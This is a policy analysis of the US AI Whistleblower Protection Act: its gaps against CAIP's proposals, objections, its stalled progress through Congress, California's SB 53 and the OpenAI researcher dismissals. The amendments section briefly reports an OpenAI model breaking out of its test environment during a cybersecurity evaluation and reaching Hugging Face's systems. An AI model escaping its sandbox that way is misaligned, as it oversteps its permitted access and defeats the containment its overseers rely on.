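| 1. No company policies that stop staff reporting | Partly met | Such policies cannot remove the bill's protections, but companies may still adopt them |
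| 2. No retaliation for reports inside the company or to the government | Partly met | A broad ban on retaliation, but no right to refuse dangerous work |
| 3. Cover for contractors, unpaid advisers, board members, interns and people who help whistleblowers | Partly met | Cover for employees and independent contractors, but not for unpaid advisers or most helpers |
| 4. NDA and arbitration terms unenforceable against protected reports | Met | No contract can waive the bill's rights or force a dispute into arbitration first |
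| 5. Trade secrets shareable with the authorities | Absent | No provision on trade secrets |
| 6. A move to federal court after 180 days | Met | The same time limit, with a jury trial |
| 7. Notice to staff of their rights | Absent | No duty to inform anyone |

The bill includes the most important part of the second requirement, but it doesn't give employees the right to refuse work they reasonably believe to be unlawful or dangerous. Congress could reasonably have left out protection for refusing work that is dangerous but legal, which was the part of CAIP's proposal most vulnerable to employees' mistakes. The case for protecting someone who refuses to break the law is much stronger, and Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues note in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2026) that federal employees already have that protection.

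The gaps in coverage matter because AI companies rely on outsiders to test their models. Gitau and colleagues describe researchers at independent evaluation organisations who test a model under a partnership with its developer and may see that the developer has reported only the flattering results. The bill would bar their own organisation from punishing them for telling the government, but it would not stop the developer, which does not employ them, from ending the partnership. It would help them even less if they raised the problem with the developer, because it protects internal reports only when they are made to someone at the worker's own employer.

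The lack of a trade secrets provision could also weaken the bill's protection for reports of dangers that break no law. The bill protects only a "lawful act", and the exemption in federal trade secret law covers only confidential reports of a suspected legal violation. If the engineer gave the senator's office secret test logs, her company could argue that she had broken trade secret law and so lost the bill's protection. She might reply that a failure to respond to a danger is a "violation" under the bill. But the bill does not forbid that failure, and a court might not accept that the label alone makes it a legal violation. CAIP's proposed change to trade secret law would have settled the question.

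Notice of rights would have been the easiest of the seven to add. CAIP's report describes an employee who knew of no way to contact the government. Without notice, such an employee could gain new rights and never hear of them.

### Broken safety commitments

CAIP also wanted to protect employees who report that their company has broken its public safety commitments, whether made on its website or at an AI summit. Wilson and colleagues reasoned that these promises were often the only standard available because so little AI regulation was in force. They included this in their first requirement, but it is a separate category of protected report, and the bill does not include it.

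The bill would still cover some broken promises. If a company misled investors about its safety testing, an employee could report a suspected breach of federal securities law. They could report it to a manager or a member of Congress as well as to the SEC, which improves on Dodd-Frank. A broken promise could also be evidence that the company had failed to respond to a danger.

But many broken promises fit neither description. CAIP accused OpenAI of breaking a pledge to devote 20% of its computing power to safety research. An employee who could prove this would have struggled to name a specific danger it caused, and the pledge might not have mattered to investors.

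Luskin, who studies AI policy at Princeton, proposed a related addition to protect reports that a company has ignored its internal safety and security protocols. She gave OpenAI's rushed testing of GPT-4o as an example. Her version would cover breaches of unpublished rules, while CAIP's would cover broken promises that the company had never turned into internal rules. Either proposal could encourage companies to promise less, but that risk seems fairly small because neither would penalise the breach itself.

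### Objections to the design

The most serious objection is to the phrase "failure to appropriately respond". Gitau and colleagues write that it has no precedent in federal whistleblower law and that courts would need years to settle its meaning. They argue that a whistleblower would have to show both a danger and an inadequate response, and that an employer could cite any response, however cosmetic, as a defence.

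They somewhat overstate the burden. The engineer would only have to show that she reasonably believed the response was inadequate, not prove that it was. But she would still need a reasonable belief about two things, while a federal employee needs one about only one thing, and she would know far less than her company about how it had responded. The words don't obviously serve the bill's purpose, and the bill would be better without them.

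"Substantial and specific danger" is easier to defend against the charge of vagueness, because lawyers advising an engineer can work from the court decisions that Tech Policy Press cites. An invented standard would have no such decisions behind it. The decisions concern federal employees, however, and a judge could not use them to determine how dangerous a particular model is.

The bill's definition of artificial intelligence is partly circular. It relies on the term "artificial system", which the bill defines as a system that uses machine learning "or other forms of artificial intelligence". This might cause trouble in a dispute over simple software, but is unlikely to in one over a frontier model.

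A second group of objections concerns enforcement. The bill relies on the Labor Department and the aviation procedure under which John Barnett's complaint against Boeing took years. In 2010, Grassley and Senator Patrick Leahy complained that the department had dismissed over 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under Sarbanes-Oxley. According to Gitau and colleagues, many failed because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of the public company.

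The option to go to court after 180 days addresses much of this, since an employee no longer has to wait for the department to finish. But the employee must still wait about six months, quite possibly without a salary, before suing. The deadline for complaining to the department is also short. The aviation law gives workers 90 days, and the bill doesn't change that limit. The bill gives employees years to go to court, which Gitau and colleagues count among its strengths, but only if they have first complained to the department. Someone who took four months to find a lawyer might therefore have no case.

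Double back pay may not be generous for AI employees. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures showing median pay of about $557,000 a year for engineers at Anthropic, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. Courts have not settled whether back pay includes unvested equity. If it does not, doubling a year's lost salary would give that median engineer roughly $480,000 to $620,000, about what they would have earned by keeping quiet. A court could add compensation for the lost equity, but an employee could not count on it when deciding whether to speak up.

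The bar on waivers has a similar weakness, because it helps people who already know that their NDA is unenforceable. In March 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that sweeping NDAs discourage reporting even when they have no legal force, according to Tech Policy Press. The SEC's rule against impeding whistleblowers goes further by penalising companies that impose such agreements. LawAI considered a direct ban possible, but thought it might be less controversial to make the agreements unenforceable. That was a sensible compromise if it won votes, but employees still have to find out for themselves that their NDA does not bind them.

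LawAI also recommended that any federal bill create a formal reporting channel, such as a hotline or a designated office. The Grassley bill does not create one, so an engineer would have to decide which regulator was the "appropriate" one to tell about a dangerous AI model. Even so, Bullock and Arnold concluded that the bill met almost all of LawAI's criteria.

These objections come mostly from people who wanted a stronger bill, and Gitau and colleagues published theirs in July 2026 with amendments to address them. No AI company or trade association is on record opposing the bill when it was introduced. Bullock and Arnold reported no substantial pushback from industry in June 2025. They noted that Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who usually opposes regulation, had reacted favourably to California's AI whistleblower bill. But the companies' silence is weak evidence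 of support. None of the federal bill's six original endorsers was an AI company, and a company that disliked the bill had little reason to attack it publicly while it was in committee.

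## What became of the bill and of CAIP, from mid-2025 to December 2026

By June 2026, thirteen months after Grassley introduced it, his bill had not advanced in the Senate. Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a tracking page for people who want to lobby for the bill, shows no action after its referral to the labor committee. The bill had gained one more cosponsor, a Democrat, but only one of the committee's 23 members and none of its ten Democrats had cosponsored it. The companion bill went to the House Committee on Education and Workforce. Neither bill had become law by early December 2026.

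The bill was probably a low priority for the committee, almost none of whose members had sponsored or cosponsored it. There is no sign that opponents killed it. Supporters kept up some pressure. Gitau and colleagues list a second coalition letter, dated 2 December 2025, that supported the bill and opposed federal preemption, meaning a national law that overrides state rules on AI.

### The attempt to use the defence bill

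Grassley then tried to bypass the committee through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets US defence policy each year. Members try to attach unrelated measures to the NDAA because Congress nearly always passes it. On 24 June 2026, Grassley and Coons filed amendment 6115 to S. 4784, the Senate's version of the NDAA, to add whistleblower protections nearly identical to the bill's.

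Filing an amendment doesn't guarantee a vote, but it lets the sponsors ask for one if the Senate goes on to debate the bill. The Congressional Record (2026), the official account of proceedings, lists amendment 6115 as "ordered to lie on the table", which at this stage means that it is awaiting possible consideration, not that it was defeated. It had a lot of competition, since the same day's list has more than 230 amendments.

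The amendment seems to differ little from the bill. Tech Policy Press credits it with extending protection to contractors, but the original bill already covered independent contractors. The clearest difference is in the number of senators sponsoring each, which was six for the bill at its introduction and two for the amendment.

The Senate never held the floor debate. In July, Senate Democrats blocked the defence bill over the Trump administration's handling of the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*. The vote to take up the bill was 50 to 46, short of the 60 needed. The House passed its own version by 216 to 212 on 22 July. In September POGO, a watchdog group that lobbies on the defence bill, thought the Senate might negotiate with the House using only the text written by the Senate's armed services committee.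 That text did not include the amendment Grassley and Coons had filed to it.

That left the negotiators, who can add provisions that neither chamber has voted on. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reported that Senate Majority Leader John Thune took a first procedural step on 3 December 2026 towards a package combining the defence bill with temporary government funding. As of 7 December the Senate had still not released the text, so the public could not yet tell whether amendment 6115 had survived. House Republican leaders preferred to pass the funding alone and perhaps take up the defence bill the following week, according to Political Wire's *Thune Eyes ‘Megadeal’ as Shutdown Looms* (2026).

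If the bill has not passed, it has only until 3 January 2027, when this Congress ends and all unpassed bills lapse. Grassley's term runs until 2029, so he could introduce it again, but it would need a new number and a new committee referral. Democrats also take control of the House on 3 January, which may help slightly because most of the bill's House sponsors were Democrats.

### CAIP runs out of money

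CAIP was not there to lobby for any of this. In May 2025, the month Grassley introduced the bill, Green-Lowe appealed for donations on LessWrong. He wrote that CAIP had been unable to get money from traditional donors and would have to shut down within about a month without new funding. The appeal evidently failed. According to a notice on CAIP's website, it has run out of funding and stopped most of its work. The notice is undated, but the site still describes the June 2025 whistleblower report as CAIP's latest research, so the work probably stopped soon after that report.

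CAIP had depended on individual donors, some of whom had made their money in the dot-com boom or at hedge funds, and on seed funding through an organisation sponsored by Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer. CAIP refused money from companies that build AI, which protected its independence but ruled out the richest potential donors in its field.

CAIP continued two activities, a network that trains young advocates and a free, confidential service in which Green-Lowe and volunteer experts comment on draft legislation. It may therefore have advised on later whistleblower proposals, but this is impossible to check because the service is confidential. CAIP also kept its legal status as a lobbying nonprofit and said many of its staff would return if it received funding.

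CAIP's closure probably did the bill only modest harm. The other five endorsers remained, and the National Whistleblower Center ran a campaign asking people to contact their senators. Karl Koch of AIWI and Abra Ganz of the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, two of CAIP's co-authors on the June report, continued to make the more detailed argument.

### The amendments proposed in July 2026

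Koch and Ganz wrote the July 2026 paper with Mark Gitau and Raqda Sayidali. They wanted Congress to pass the bill, ideally with changes in five categories.

The first category is what people can report. Gitau and colleagues would delete the words "failure to appropriately respond", so that a substantial and specific danger would be enough by itself. The change would matter in a case like one described by Tech Policy Press, in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An employee who had foreseen this and warned a manager before the test would have been reporting a danger that OpenAI had not yet had a chance to respond to.

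They would also protect reports that a company has broken a state AI law. The Grassley bill covers only federal law, although the states have written most AI-specific rules. Protection would also extend to people who help a colleague make a report or who refuse an order they reasonably believe to be illegal, which restores the safer part of what CAIP had asked for.

The second category is who can report. The bill leaves out staff of outside organisations that test models, so the paper proposes covering anyone to whom a developer has given access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. Congress did something similar in the NDAA for 2013, which protected employees of federal contractors who report wrongdoing, even though the government does not employ them.

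Third, under the bill, a company that retaliates owes money to the employee but pays no fine. Gitau and colleagues argue that a payout of $600,000 means little to a company that spends $6 billion a year on stock for its staff. They propose fines of up to 1% of worldwide annual revenue for each violation, or up to $50 million for a company with $5 billion in revenue. This is sensible because a fine that grows with the company remains a deterrent.

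Their proposal for criminal penalties is harder to defend. A manager who knowingly retaliated could go to prison for up to a year, or up to five years if the whistleblower had reported a substantial and specific danger to public health, safety or national security. The bill exists mainly to protect reports of that kind, so the higher maximum would apply to most AI safety cases. The penalties would also give companies a good reason to start opposing a bill they had so far left alone.

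The fourth category, remedies, contains the most proposals. Back pay would explicitly include equity, because courts have not settled whether it does. The Labor Department could ask a court to keep an employee in their job during the case. A company would break the law merely by imposing an agreement that could discourage a protected report, as it already would under the SEC's rule.

The paper's proposal would also protect foreign workers. Many AI researchers are in the United States on visas that depend on their employer, so losing a job can mean having to leave the country. Under the proposal, withdrawing a visa petition would count as retaliation, and the worker could stay and work for up to two years at a time while the complaint was pending. But the model for this provision, the POWER Act, is itself only a proposal, and it is very hard to get anything on immigration through Congress.

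The paper also proposes presuming retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, leaving the employer to prove otherwise. California already has such a rule. Tech Policy Press gives a case where such a rule might matter. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. If her objections had counted as protected reports, the presumption would have required OpenAI to prove its explanation. The presumption would add fairly little to the existing bill, which already requires an employee to show only that the report contributed to the punishment. Close timing is often good evidence of that.

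The last category covers where people can report. Gitau and colleagues would protect someone who goes public after official channels have failed to act within a reasonable time, or who reasonably believes that the danger is imminent and serious. Under their proposal, the engineer who told a journalist after a senator's office had ignored her for months would have a claim. CAIP never asked for this protection, and Gitau and colleagues acknowledge that it has no US precedent.

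The third condition is much looser. It would protect anyone who reasonably believes that using official channels would be futile or lead to retaliation. Fear of retaliation is the reason for the law, and many employees could honestly claim it. The exception might then become the normal route, so Congress would be wiser to adopt only the first two conditions.

### What California passed

While the federal bill was pending, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. It mainly requires developers of the most advanced models to disclose how they manage risk, but it also gives some of their employees whistleblower protection.

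SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of "critical safety incidents". They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. The law protects reports that the developer has violated SB 53 or that a "catastrophic risk" has created a specific and substantial danger. To count as catastrophic, a risk must involve a single incident causing more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

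Critics objected that late changes had narrowed the law by dropping contractors and unpaid advisers, whom earlier versions covered. The criticism is fair, and limiting protection to safety staff is just as damaging. A product engineer who finds that users can easily bypass a filter may have no protection under SB 53, because managing that risk is not part of their job. The Grassley bill would cover any employee.

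In other respects, California's SB 53 went further than Grassley's bill and came closer to CAIP's proposals. It bars developers from adopting contracts or policies that prevent protected reports, and requires them to tell covered staff about their rights. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

The California law achieves part of what CAIP wanted on broken promises. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so breaking the framework breaks the law, and a covered employee can report it. A pledge made in a speech or a blog post would not be covered. The federal bill would not protect a report about a broken framework merely because the company had violated California law, which is a good reason to adopt the proposed amendment on state violations.

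### Other bills in Congress

In 2026 a bipartisan group also circulated a draft of the Great American AI Act, a much broader bill that includes whistleblower protections. Tech Policy Press considers the Grassley bill the most robust federal proposal so far, chiefly because it protects people who report dangers that are not illegal.

By early December three more proposals to regulate frontier AI were before Congress: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Transformer reported that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and that none would override stronger state laws. For whistleblowers, the most interesting part is the regulator, which would give them an obvious agency to tell about a dangerous model. CAIP had paired a regulator with whistleblower protection in 2024, and the two would work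 much better together.

### The OpenAI dismissals

In October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". In a letter, the researchers said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. On 29 October, 20 House Democrats also wrote a letter about the matter.

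The public record does not show which account is right. But even if the researchers' account is entirely correct, the Grassley bill would probably not have protected what they told METR.

The bill protects reports to the government, to Congress and to certain people at the employer. METR is none of these. A lawyer would have only a weak argument that a conversation with an evaluator is an internal report. It would depend on the evaluator in effect working for the company and having authority to investigate, but evaluators' staff work for their own organisations. The bill also protects people who assist an official investigation, but a private evaluator's tests are not one. Much of what a researcher tells an evaluator is also too routine to count as a security vulnerability or an AI violation.

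The researchers would have a better case if they had earlier raised such a danger with a manager, because they could then argue that doing so contributed to their dismissal. Under the aviation procedure that the bill borrows, OpenAI would have to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. A court would consider, for example, whether the company had dismissed other people who handled information in the same way.

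The bill would therefore protect a researcher who took evidence of a serious danger to a senator's office, which may have nobody able to judge it, but not one who took the same evidence to specialists the company had invited to test the model. Congress has reason to be cautious, since a company could hardly keep anything confidential if employees could report to any outside expert. A narrower rule would avoid this problem by protecting employees who report concerns about a model to an evaluator that already has a written agreement to test it.

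Nobody has proposed specific protection for employees who report concerns to evaluators. SB 53 does not list evaluators among the recipients of protected reports, and CAIP's proposal covered only internal reports and reports to the government. The July 2026 amendments would protect the evaluator's staff, but an employee who spoke to them would have to rely on the provision covering public disclosures. The right-to-warn letter came closest, with its request for an anonymous channel to an independent organisation.
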